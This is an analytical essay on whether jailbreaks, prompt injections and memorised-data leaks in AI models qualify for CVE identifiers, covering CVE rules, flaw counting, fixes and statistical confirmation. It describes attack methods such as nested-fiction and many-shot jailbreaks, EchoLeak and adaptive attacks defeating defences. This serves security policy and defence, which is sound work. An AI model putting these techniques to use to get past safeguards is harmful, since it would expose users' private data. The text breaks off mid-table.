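The word "implicit" means that the policy need not be written down. This causes little trouble in ordinary software because people mostly share the same expectations, such as that a login page should keep out people without a password. People agree on what a model should refuse only in extreme cases. Most would expect a public chatbot to withhold detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, but they would disagree about how much it should tell a chemistry student about toxic compounds. The same developer might also move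 the limit from one version to the next. A CNA that receives a report about a disputed case has no standard to compare the output with.

If a developer published a promise that its model never reveals one customer's files to another, a reporter would have something definite to test. CVE's rules already take suppliers' promises into account in a similar case. Physical attacks normally don't count as vulnerabilities, but they can if the product has a specific security feature, supported claim or policy against them. The CVE Program gives the example of a product that deletes its user's data after several failed logins. If an attacker can get around that defence, the product has a vulnerability.

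The drawback is that this approach rewards developers for being vague, because CNAs can establish a violation of exact published limits much more easily than a violation of a general promise to be responsible.

The working group also discussed a slightly easier case, whether a language model that writes insecure code should itself get a CVE ID. According to the workshop notes, models can write both secure and insecure code, judging them might require statistical methods, and poor responses don't receive CVE IDs. This seems right, since a general-purpose model has no policy of writing only secure code, and the person who uses the code can inspect it.

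The group also asked about "unintended access to reasoning". Some models produce working notes before they answer, and developers may hide these notes from users. If a user obtains them, the developer has lost control of specific information it meant to keep private, which is much closer to an ordinary confidentiality flaw than a rude or dangerous answer is.

### Bypassing an imperfect defence

Rule 4.1.6 is the best argument against CVE IDs for jailbreaks, though NVIDIA doesn't use it. Under this rule, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. An exploit mitigation makes other flaws harder to exploit without removing them. The rule gives two examples of exceptions: the technique may be "fundamentally ineffective", or its implementation may contain a specific vulnerability.

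The likely purpose is to keep the catalogue from filling with records of every miss by a spam filter or antivirus program. These misses happen every day, and recording each one would tell readers little.

In the version of the rules that took effect in August 2024, rule 4.1.7 excluded "detection bypass attacks", but allowed exceptions, such as when a product missed a specific pattern that its supplier had openly claimed it could detect. The current wording adds exploit mitigations to the exclusion, limits the exclusion to techniques that are inherently imperfect, and drops the example about the supplier's claims.

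The lost example from the 2024 wording almost exactly described the case of an AI developer advertising that its filter blocked a particular published jailbreak when the jailbreak still worked. Today a reporter would do better to show that the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a bug. A CNA could still rely on the broken promise, because the exceptions are only examples and the definition covers violations of explicit policies.

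A separate filter fits rule 4.1.6 easily because it tries to recognise bad inputs or outputs and sometimes fails. If an attacker gets past it by rewording a request, the rule counts against assigning a CVE ID. The exception applies if the implementation has a specific vulnerability, such as reading only a certain number of characters, so that an attacker can put the request after that point.

Refusals that come from the weights are a less clear case. A model has to recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, so one can describe refusal as a kind of detection, and developers know that trained refusals are unreliable. But detectors and mitigations normally protect something separate, as antivirus software protects the rest of the computer, while a refusal is part of the model's own behaviour. Where the refusal determines who may obtain a service or some data, it acts more like a login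 page, and no CNA would dismiss a login page bypass because login pages are inherently imperfect.

Rule 4.1.6 probably covers most jailbreaks of general-purpose chatbots, where refusals reduce the risk of misuse and few people expect them to eliminate it. The rule fits poorly where a refusal is the only thing stopping an attacker from getting private data. NVIDIA could reasonably reply that an application designed that way is itself at fault and should get the CVE ID. That objection is sound if the application's developer knew about the data and chose to rely on the refusal. It doesn't apply to the memorised email, where the data is in the model's weights.

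The exception for "fundamentally ineffective" techniques has no threshold, so CNAs have to decide for themselves when it applies. The 2019 bypass of Cylance's antivirus might qualify, since it reportedly worked on most of the malicious files tested. A jailbreak that worked with almost any request might also qualify, but one that worked only occasionally would not.

Nor does the rule excuse everything that follows from a bypass. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, getting past the filter for prompt injections might not have qualified for a CVE ID, but leaking the data did. The flaw in Proofpoint's email filter divides in a similar way. Writing spam that fools the scoring model looks like an excluded bypass, while exposing the scores in message headers looks like a specific flaw in the implementation. (The Proofpoint record dates from 2020, and the CVE Program doesn't apply changes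 in its rules to existing records.)

### Who decides in doubtful cases?

CNAs may not reject a report merely because the flaw is in an AI system. Rule 4.2.3 forbids them to use the type of technology as "the sole basis" for deciding on assignment, and lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. The rule was already in the 2024 version. According to the CVE Program's notes, the presentation at that year's workshop described cloud, AI and any other technology as open to CVE assignment.

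The rule has limited effect. A CNA would break it by rejecting every report about model weights without considering what had happened. Despite the title of its post, NVIDIA argues on other grounds, such as the lack of a security violation and the limited use of an ID to customers. OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks is also based on the kind of problem. Its statement that it will "generally not reserve" CVE IDs for server-side issues comes closer to breaking the rule, since cloud services are another of its examples, but "generally" allows exceptions.

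Rule 4.4.3 is more helpful to people who want AI flaws in CVE. If a CNA has made a reasonable effort in good faith and still can't reach a clear decision, it should "err on the side of assignment". The CVE Program explains that an ID lets people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue. Under the rules, CNAs also have to use their judgment on matters that include the violation of a security policy or claim, and should consult others about unusual cases. A CNA that still can't tell whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability after a reasonable effort should therefore lean towards giving it an ID.

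However, the rule applies only to a CNA that is in doubt. OpenAI is not in doubt about jailbreaks, because it has a written exclusion for them. A CNA persuaded by rule 4.1.6 would not be in doubt either. The rule is also a recommendation rather than a requirement, because it uses "should" instead of "must".

Suppliers do not make the final decision, though. Under the rules, other CNAs should agree with a supplier that decides its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching advice to accept a supplier's denial. For a flaw that is already public, the supplier's CNA gets the first chance to assign an ID. If it declines, or fails to answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another suitable CNA to assign the ID. According to a comment in the notes from the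 2024 workshop, the programme has no mechanism to block an assignment, and a supplier who objects can only dispute the record afterwards.

So OpenAI's policy doesn't by itself keep a published jailbreak out of CVE. A Root could disagree with the company, but it would have to decide whether the behaviour violated a security policy, probably while knowing less about the product than OpenAI does.

### The CVE AI Working Group

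According to Keller, the CVE Program has had a group working on these questions since August 2024. At the October workshop, the group's progress was mostly administrative. It had written a charter, named a chair and agreed how often to meet. It had also concluded that CVE does not cover every problem with an AI model, and wanted to define clearly which ones it does cover. Its open questions included whether CVE should cover system-level flaws, such as command injection, that arise when a model is working as intended. NVIDIA later answered that it should, and that the ID should go to the system.

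By December the group had 30 members and had designed a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. The CVE Board's minutes of 11 December 2024 also record one member's worry that outside organisations would shape CVE's scope for AI if the programme didn't set clear limits soon. The Board's minutes of 8 January 2025 show that the group was drafting a document to clarify the programme's position. Board members broadly agreed to publish a blog post as well, partly so the eventual guidance would not surprise people.

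The survey asked members for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign an ID. The CVE Board's minutes of 22 January 2025 describe the results as "surprisingly mixed". The minutes contain no figures, and the phrase may not be a careful summary, since Microsoft's Copilot drafted the minutes before staff reviewed them. Still, the members had volunteered to work on this problem. If they disagreed about particular cases, individual CNAs will too, and rule 4.4.3 might apply more often than the confident statements from NVIDIA and OpenAI suggest.

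The same minutes show the group trying to agree on its terms, including how a model, a system, an architecture and parameters differ. Unsettled terms may explain some of the disagreement, because people who use "model" to mean the weights and people who use it to mean the whole chatbot could give opposite answers about the same flaw.

The group published its blog post on 18 February 2025 as a consultation, with formal guidance still to come. According to the CVE Board's minutes of 19 February 2025, the post drew on comments from a sister group that was writing and revising CWE entries for AI, and its authors wanted responses from CNAs and others in the field.

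According to Keller's second-hand account of its early conclusions, the group wanted to distinguish between two kinds of prompt injection. Those that amount to bypassing detection generally would not qualify, but those that result in a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or the exposure of personal data, could. This distinction closely follows the rules on detection bypass and security impact, and would exclude most jailbreaks but include EchoLeak. By the same reasoning, the memorised email might qualify because it exposes personal data, although Keller's summary covers only prompt injection.

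By autumn the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Board's minutes of 1 October 2025, the draft mainly covered prompt injection and bugs in loading model files, the type of flaw found in PyTorch. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members wanted the playbook to distinguish vulnerabilities precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

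The working group's position resembles NVIDIA's but is weaker. The group says that *most* issues arise in applications, which allows for some flaws in models to meet the definition. The two views may also have a common source, because Erick Galinkin, who presented the group's progress with Scott Lawler in 2024, appears as "of NVIDIA" in the CVE Program's notes from a July 2026 forum. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the two had no people in common.

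That forum was about AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software, and its notes don't mention the playbook. The rules that took effect the following month have no special provision for AI models in the part on what counts as a vulnerability. A CNA still has to apply the general rules on security impact, security policy and imperfect defences to a reported model flaw.

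## Can one CVE ID fit a flaw that many models share and no patch removes?

Even when a model flaw meets CVE's definition, a CNA still has to decide how many vulnerabilities to count. NVIDIA argues that CVE exists to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". A jailbreak that works on a dozen models and returns in new wording after each update seems neither discrete nor fixable. But ordinary software also has flaws that many products share or that nobody can fully fix, and the CVE Program has rules for counting them.

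### The counting rules

CVE rule 4.2.11 sets the test of whether flaws are independently fixable. Under rule 4.2.12, a CNA that can't tell should assign only one ID.

Rule 4.2.13 covers a single flaw that affects several products. If the products share the vulnerable code, as fifty programs might share one image library, the CNA must not assign more than one ID. If they don't share it, or the CNA isn't sure, each product should get its own ID.

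Rule 4.2.14 applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or specification, such as a communications protocol. If there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification, the CNA must assign a separate ID to each implementation known to be vulnerable. If there is no secure way, the CNA must assign a single ID to cover them all. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate IDs.

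A CNA therefore assigns one ID when it is unsure about fixes, but several when it is unsure about shared code or secure use. This difference matters less for ordinary software, where someone can usually compare the code. With a model, a CNA may be unsure about all three.

### One jailbreak on five models

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, offer five models. Alder trained its two models separately. Birch trained one from scratch and made the other by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which means training it further on Birch's own examples. Cedar made its only model by fine-tuning the same open-weight model. The same jailbreak works on all five. Assume the models' refusals control who may use a sensitive service, so the jailbreak can count as a vulnerability.

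| Reading of the case | CVE IDs |
|---|---|
| The companies can fix each model separately, and no two models share code | Five |
| The same, except that weights from a common source count as shared code | Four |
| The flaw is in the filters, and each company uses one filter for all its models | Three |
| The CNA can't tell whether the five issues are independently fixable | One |
| There is no secure way to use a language model on untrusted text | One |
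| Refusals are an inherently imperfect defence, or this is a type of weakness that belongs in CWE | None |

The difference between four and five depends on what counts as "code". Weights are not code in the usual sense, but a company can copy them into its product, flaws included, much as it copies a library. Fine-tuning then changes the weights, and nobody can identify which ones cause the jailbreak the way they could identify a faulty line of code. A CNA that is unsure whether the two models still share the flaw should assign separate IDs.

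If Birch and Cedar are CNAs and conclude that the flaw came from the original weights, they must notify the company that released those weights. If that company is also a CNA, it gets the first chance to assign the ID. This process wouldn't work if the original model had no safety training, because it would have had no refusals to bypass.

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that each worked on several services with almost identical wording. The first, called "Inception", nests one fictional scenario inside another and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The second asks the model how it should *not* reply to a request and affected seven. CERT Coordination Center numbered each jailbreak separately within one note, so it counted techniques rather than models, and it listed no CVE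 ID.

DeepSeek replied that it considered the reported problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. It is unclear whether DeepSeek shares the flaw, because the note lists it as "Not Affected" by Inception in one place and among the affected services in another.

Three months earlier, CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had covered a jailbreak of one product that used questions about a period in history. That was much easier to count as a single vulnerability, though the count would be less clear if the same questions also worked on another model.

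### How attacks transfer between models

Some evidence supports treating related models as sharing a flaw. Tan, Wen and colleagues (*One Leak Away*, 2025) generated jailbreak prompts on several openly released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts made on a fine-tuned model's own ancestor worked significantly better than prompts made on unrelated models. Birch's and Cedar's models could well have inherited a common weakness, even though neither company can locate it.

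But attacks also transfer between models with no common ancestor. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that transfer depends on how strong a jailbreak is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. They increased transfer by training one model on another's answers to harmless questions. This similarity is a matter of degree, but rule 4.2.13 requires a yes or no answer about shared code.

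Transfer between models was also lopsided in a large prompt injection competition. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected attacks from 464 participants on 13 models, then reran 2,679 successful ones on all 13. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus but succeeded 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

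*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern. On average, 82.5% of the tasks that attackers hijacked on GPT-5 were also vulnerable on another model, compared with 39.1% of those hijacked on DeepSeek-R1. The competition's figures may overstate transfer somewhat, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model to the next.

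These results partly support NVIDIA's objection that an ID for one model merely restates a problem common to all models, because attacks that beat the strongest models often expose a general problem. But Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on none of the closed models. Qwen's users would learn something from a record of those attacks that they wouldn't learn from a general warning about prompt injection.

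The competition also shows that flaws can be counted in several ways. Participants produced 8,648 successful attacks. The researchers sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, and separately found five clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The 63 attacks in the largest cluster worked, between them, on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Counting one flaw per model would give 13 flaws, one per strategy would give 27, and one per cluster would give five.

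Thousands of different inputs can crash an ordinary program through the same bug. Developers work out how many bugs there are by finding the faulty code. For most jailbreaks and prompt injections, nobody has found an equivalent cause inside the model, so any count of flaws based on prompts is provisional.

### Is there a secure way to use a language model?

Under rule 4.2.14, the answer could decide whether a shared flaw gets one ID or many. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences with an AI attacker that adjusted its approach after each failure. Over more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a check in the application's own code that inspected each reply before the user saw it. None of 15,000 attacks got past it.

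That check protected specific secrets, so it could presumably be programmed to look for them. Recognising every possible set of weapon instructions would be much harder. Still, the experiment suggests that some uses of a language model can be secure even when the model isn't. Dziemian and colleagues similarly recommend limiting what an AI agent can do and keeping untrusted text out of decisions about its actions.

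If a CNA accepts that such designs are secure, it must assign an ID to each application known to be vulnerable because it lacks such a design. This matches the existing records for GitLab, Theia and Microsoft's Copilot, and is close to NVIDIA's position.

If a CNA decides that no secure way exists, the rule would require one ID for prompt injection in every affected product, and separate records for GitLab and Copilot would look like duplicates. GitLab customers would be worse off, because a record for language models in general wouldn't list which version of GitLab to install. There would also be no obvious supplier to maintain the record.

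The single-ID reading is more plausible for a jailbreak where the harm is the model's answer itself, because the application has fewer ways to contain that harm. Even then, "language models" would have to count as the other product whose functionality everyone uses, which stretches the rule. CERT/CC researchers had much the same difficulty with an older kind of model.

### The case of the algorithm with no owner

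In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center published VU#425163, a note about classifiers trained by gradient descent. This standard method for training neural networks repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors.

Training is meant to find weights θ that minimise the expected loss E[L(f(θ, x), y)], where f is the network, x is an input, y is its correct label and L measures the error. Finding the best weights is usually impractical, so gradient descent finds a good enough set, θ̂. The flaw is that an attacker can take an input x and find another input x′, less than a tiny distance ε away, that the trained network labels completely differently.

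Attacks took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. In one, patterned glasses caused a facial recognition system to misidentify the wearer. In another, stickers on a closed road course caused a Tesla on Autopilot to change lanes. The CERT Coordination Center knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary defences around the model and adversarial training, which adds manipulated examples to the training data. Adversarial training makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. The warning listed no affected suppliers because it was about an algorithm.

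*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) used this note for a thought experiment about what would change if such flaws had CVE IDs. Three of the paper's four authors had helped write the note. They then repeated the exercise for individual trained models, using a T-shirt whose printed pattern stopped two well-known image models from detecting the wearer. They called the imaginary record "CVE-tee".

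| Task | If the algorithm had an ID | If trained models had IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Academics who study these attacks would become vulnerability researchers, and models using the algorithm would share its ID | The same researchers would be involved, and every released model would have open IDs |
| Intake | There would be few flaws, but the worst-case severity score would be 10.0 | There would be many more flaws, most of them presumably rated critical |
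| Analysis | Users would struggle to learn which products use the algorithm | A specific attack would make it easier to develop defences |
| Coordination | Nobody would know which suppliers to notify about a problem already public for years | The same problem would remain, and researchers might become less willing to share models |
| Disclosure | Academics' habit of publishing without warning would conflict with security teams' expectation of advance notice | The same conflict would arise |
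| Response | Scanners would probably miss the flaw, and advice would be general | Finding affected systems would still be hard, but advice could be specific, such as using infrared cameras |

Assigning CVE IDs to models works somewhat better than assigning one to gradient descent, mostly because it gives people something concrete to discuss. A security team can decide whether a T-shirt printed to fool a model threatens its cameras, but it can do very little with a report that gradient descent is vulnerable.

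Spring and colleagues also tested VU#425163 against the 2020 rules, which contained an earlier version of rule 4.2.14. They compared the flaw with the known errors of floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle decimal numbers. Programmers know how to avoid those errors, so each program that fails to do so gets its own ID. But nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the rules seemed to require one ID for the algorithm.

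Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts nevertheless preferred to treat the flaw as a type of weakness, which would belong in CWE. Gradient descent had no owner, and some models trained with it never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also require staff to fix anything with a CVE ID promptly, and this flaw had no patch to install.

The authors did not firmly recommend or oppose IDs. They thought the existing rules could stay as they were and that IDs for models would add no more than several hundred records a year. But these IDs would stay open indefinitely, and severity scoring probably wouldn't suit them. The authors still considered many of the changes desirable, because IDs might get academic researchers and security teams talking to each other.

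Their reading of the rules is harder to defend today. The 2020 rules explicitly avoided a strict definition of a vulnerability, but the current definition begins with weaknesses "in a Product". A published model fits this definition more easily than a mathematical method that nobody supplies. VU#425163 also formally covers only classifiers, so it doesn't settle how to count jailbreaks of language models, even though developers also train those models with gradient descent.

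### What counts as fixing a model?

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the flaw in place. A code patch is usually a fix. PyTorch 2.6.0, for example, was a fix that users could install without relearning the rest of the library.

Developers have several ways to deal with a flaw in a model:

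- Filtering blocks known attacks before they reach the model, or harmful answers before they reach the user. It is often the quickest option, but it leaves the weights unchanged and is therefore a mitigation.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to respond properly to examples of the attack. It changes the weights, but may affect unrelated behaviour, such as by making the model refuse harmless requests.
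- Retraining from scratch can remove poisoned or private data if the developer knows which data to leave out. It is usually the most expensive option, and the resulting model may have new flaws.
- Withdrawal ends the problem for a hosted model. It can't recall copies of an open-weight model, or the products that other companies have already built from it.

At least one CVE ID covers a flaw that the supplier addressed by changing a model. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple resolved by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple didn't release details, so outsiders can't tell whether it removed the weakness or just made it harder to exploit. Still, the case counts against any claim that fixes must be made outside the model.

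Such changes may not hold up against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. The researchers bypassed all 12 with attacks designed to counter each defence, and most of them failed more than 90% of the time.

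This is strong evidence against calling a defence a fix just because it stops the reported prompt. It is weaker evidence that the defences are useless, since the researchers used considerable resources that many attackers wouldn't. A defence that experts can break may still be worth having, but a record shouldn't say it removed the vulnerability.

Repairs to the weights have had mixed results. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studied models whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Editing the weights restored refusals in four models in the basic test. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the repair weakened after ordinary changes to the training setup and failed against an attacker who adapted to it.

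*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) gives a more encouraging example. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with forbidden requests, so that the model continues the pattern. Fine-tuning against this attack reduced unnecessary refusals and left the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt essentially intact. The side effects were small. AI judges preferred the tuned model's refusals but the original model's ordinary answers, and the tuned model explained itself less and used fewer lists.

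Fine-tuning doesn't always damage a model, at least when it targets one well-defined type of attack, but a developer still has to check for damage. *PatchBench* (2026), for instance, tests each repair on 19 reworded versions of the original harmful prompt and on ten harmless prompts.

Code patches can also be incomplete. Under rule 4.2.8, a CNA may treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability or keep using the old ID. That flexibility would help with a jailbreak that returns in another form, but two CNAs could count the same series of failed repairs differently.

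Shared weights also make repairs slower. If the company that released the model that Birch and Cedar fine-tuned publishes a better version, each would have to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing to use it, rather than just installing it like an updated library. Otherwise, each could try to repair its existing model separately. Both would need to know about the flaw, which is an argument for a shared ID even if their remedies differ.

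### Protocols, processors and flaws without fixes

Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign IDs "whether or not a Fix is available", and they should also cover products whose suppliers no longer issue fixes. NVIDIA's phrase "discrete, fixable weaknesses" is therefore too narrow. But CVE counts flaws by whether people could fix them *independently*, and when nobody knows how to fix a flaw, a CNA can only guess whether that is possible. In that case, rule 4.2.12 favours a single ID.

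CVE IDs have also long covered flaws in shared designs. Spring and colleagues point to CVE-2014-3566 in the TLS family of protocols, which encrypt web traffic, and CVE-2019-9506 in Bluetooth. Many companies had written their own software for these protocols, but each flaw was in the shared specification, so one ID covered every company's version. These cases refute the objection that a CVE ID can't apply to products from several competing suppliers.

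Protocols are only partly comparable to models, because a protocol has a written specification and usually a standards body that can change it. Every product that follows a flawed specification has the same flaw. Language models have no common specification, and an attack that works on one may fail on another, as the results for Qwen and Claude show. A record for a shared jailbreak would need evidence for each model it lists.

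MD5, an algorithm for making short fingerprints of data, is a closer match for gradient descent. CVE-2004-2761 covers a mathematical weakness in MD5 that lets attackers create two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint. No patch can fix this weakness, but MD5's users could switch to another algorithm. CERT/CC could offer no such replacement for gradient descent, so assigning an ID would have worried people without giving them an alternative.

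Processor flaws are the best precedent for incomplete remedies. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploited the way modern processors predict which instructions they will need next. It affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, and replacing them all was impractical. Each variant received its own CVE ID, which covered several manufacturers, and suppliers used those IDs to describe software changes that reduced the risk but sometimes slowed the processors.

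A record for one reproducible jailbreak on five named models, with each company's mitigation, would look quite similar to a Spectre record. The main difference is that the Spectre researchers could explain which processor mechanism each variant exploited, so others could judge whether a new attack was another variant or a new flaw. With a jailbreak, a CNA might have only the prompts and the models' answers to judge by.

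## How can a flaw that appears only some of the time be confirmed and scored?

The same prompt can get a forbidden answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. This makes it harder for a CNA that has only prompts and answers to judge by to confirm a flaw and say how severe it is.

### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. The serving code converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. The probability of token i is

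p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest token, and a temperature of zero means always choosing it.

Suppose a model's response to a jailbreak always begins with either "Sure", after which it complies, or "Sorry", after which it refuses. If it begins with "Sure" 15% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would do so only 3% of the time at 0.5 and never at zero. Three testers using these temperatures could therefore report success rates of 15%, 3% and 0% for the same prompt and weights.

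A hosted model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. The service usually processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. The difference rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token.

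The text a user types is only part of the model's input, which may also include a system prompt, earlier messages, search results and the date. The company may have changed the model or its filters since the last attempt.

A screenshot of one harmful answer proves little, even if it is genuine. Someone who ran a prompt 200 times and posted the only success would have the same screenshot as someone whose prompt works every time.

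### When does a mistake become a flaw?

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that reports about models, unlike those about ordinary software, must meet a threshold of statistical validity, because everyone expects a trained model to make mistakes. Users of a spam filter know that it will miss some messages, so a report of one miss is of little use to the developer. Even thousands of misses may only call for an update to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get spam past the filter.

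They don't give a number for the threshold. Some failures are unacceptable even once, while others become a problem only in aggregate, across as many as billions of data points. Somebody has to decide case by case, and can get it wrong either way. A reporter may pick examples that make a sound system look broken, or a developer may dismiss a valid report by saying the system is performing within its normal limits, which outsiders can't check.

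Cattell and colleagues propose that developers state in advance what a system is for and, where possible, how often it fails. These statements would be the basis of a separate disclosure system. One example is a malware detector with a stated false negative rate of 0.1, meaning that it misses 10% of malicious files. If a tester picks 20 malicious files at random and the detector misses three, the result is weak evidence of a flaw, because a detector that met its stated rate exactly would do at least that badly in about a third of such tests. Thirty misses in 200 files is the same rate but stronger evidence, because a detector that met its stated rate would do at least that badly only about 2% of the time. If the developer had stated that the detector never misses a malicious file, a single miss would be enough to confirm a flaw.

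The threshold argument is strongest for claims about rates, including claims about bias, which Cattell and colleagues wanted their system to cover. It is weaker for many security flaws. When a model completes a customer's private email, someone with the original can check the match, and the model would be unlikely to guess a detail such as an account number by chance. One success shows that the model can leak the email, while the success rate affects how easily an attacker could obtain it. CVE's rules call for reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and set no minimum success rate.

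### Two hundred reports in two days

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this approach in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. There, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its accompanying filter, WildGuard. The system's documentation made deliberately unachievable claims. Participants could earn money by showing that the system did not meet these claims, and a panel judged whether each report was important, supported by evidence and inconsistent with the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their failed attempts.

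The participants prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they gave an example of a known type of failure without showing that the failure was systematic.

During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts, while keeping a $500 award for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce single-prompt jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the panel stopped paying for them by the end of the day. One security engineer found both the original standard and this change frustrating, but he learned to demonstrate more general failures and left with $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend asking for systematic evidence while still giving limited recognition to single examples.

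They compare judging each report to a small peer review. The panel had to decide whether answers were really harmful, which sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information. Spot checks showed that the data in several reports didn't support the reports' arguments. Participants also had no way to label individual answers as safe or unsafe, and the automated scoring tools confused people more than they helped.

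While processing reports, the panel discovered that the filter was set more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with extra instructions to refuse, and OLMo could still comply. Participants did not know this. Blocking the answer would have guaranteed a refusal, so a jailbreak that worked at DEF CON might have failed against the same model and filter if the filter had been set to block.

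The exercise is better evidence of the work involved than of what CVE should accept. The panel was deciding whether OLMo's documentation needed to change, and McGregor and colleagues call the single-prompt failures it rejected "analogous to vulnerabilities". A CNA could reasonably accept some of them, but it would need people who could judge the model's answers. This panel had specialists in AI, security and law to handle reports from a fairly uniform group of hackers.

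### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a reporter runs a jailbreak 20 times and it works three times, a rate of 15%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 5% to 36%, which is a very wide range.

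A triager, the person who checks incoming reports, then tries the jailbreak ten times. If the true rate is 15%, all ten attempts will fail with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. An honest triager would therefore see no sign of a real flaw about one time in five. At lower rates, ten retries are close to useless:

| True success rate | Chance that ten retries all fail | Retries for a 95% chance of at least one success |
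|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1% | 7 |
| 15% | 20% | 19 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

A short program can run a prompt 59 times, though judging 59 answers takes longer. The triager also has to use the reporter's settings and context, or the flaw may appear at a different rate.

An attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. For models released in November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. A triager who made ten attempts on the first model would also see no successes 87% of the time. These rates are averages over many attacks, so the figures for a particular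 jailbreak could be very different.

Testing can also put an upper limit on a rate. If 300 independent trials produce no successes, the true rate is probably below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no successes only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For n trials without a success, this limit is approximately 3/n. The limit applies only to the kind of prompts tested, so 300 runs of one prompt provide very little evidence about a reworded version.

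*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. If the 720 trials had been independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried his own attack, which worked roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. Both results can be correct, because the 720 runs covered only 72 scenarios and Rehberger was free to look for a different attack.

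The same arithmetic applies to fixes. In June 2026, researchers reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company then trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified this figure. To support such a claim with 95% confidence, a tester would need to make about 300 attempts and see all of them blocked, and the result would cover only the reported technique.

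### Scoring the leaked email with CVSS

The memorised email shows what happens when someone tries to score a model flaw. For a flaw that affects only confidentiality, and only in the vulnerable system itself, version 3.1 of CVSS calculates

score = 6.42 × C + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

and rounds up to one decimal place. If there is no loss of confidentiality, the score is zero. C is 0.56 for a high loss of confidentiality and 0.22 for a low one. AV, the attack vector, is 0.85 for an attack over a network. AC, attack complexity, is 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. PR, the privileges an attacker needs, is 0.85 for none and 0.62 for an ordinary account. UI is 0.85 if no other user has to do anything.

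| Use of the model | Complexity | Privileges | Confidentiality loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
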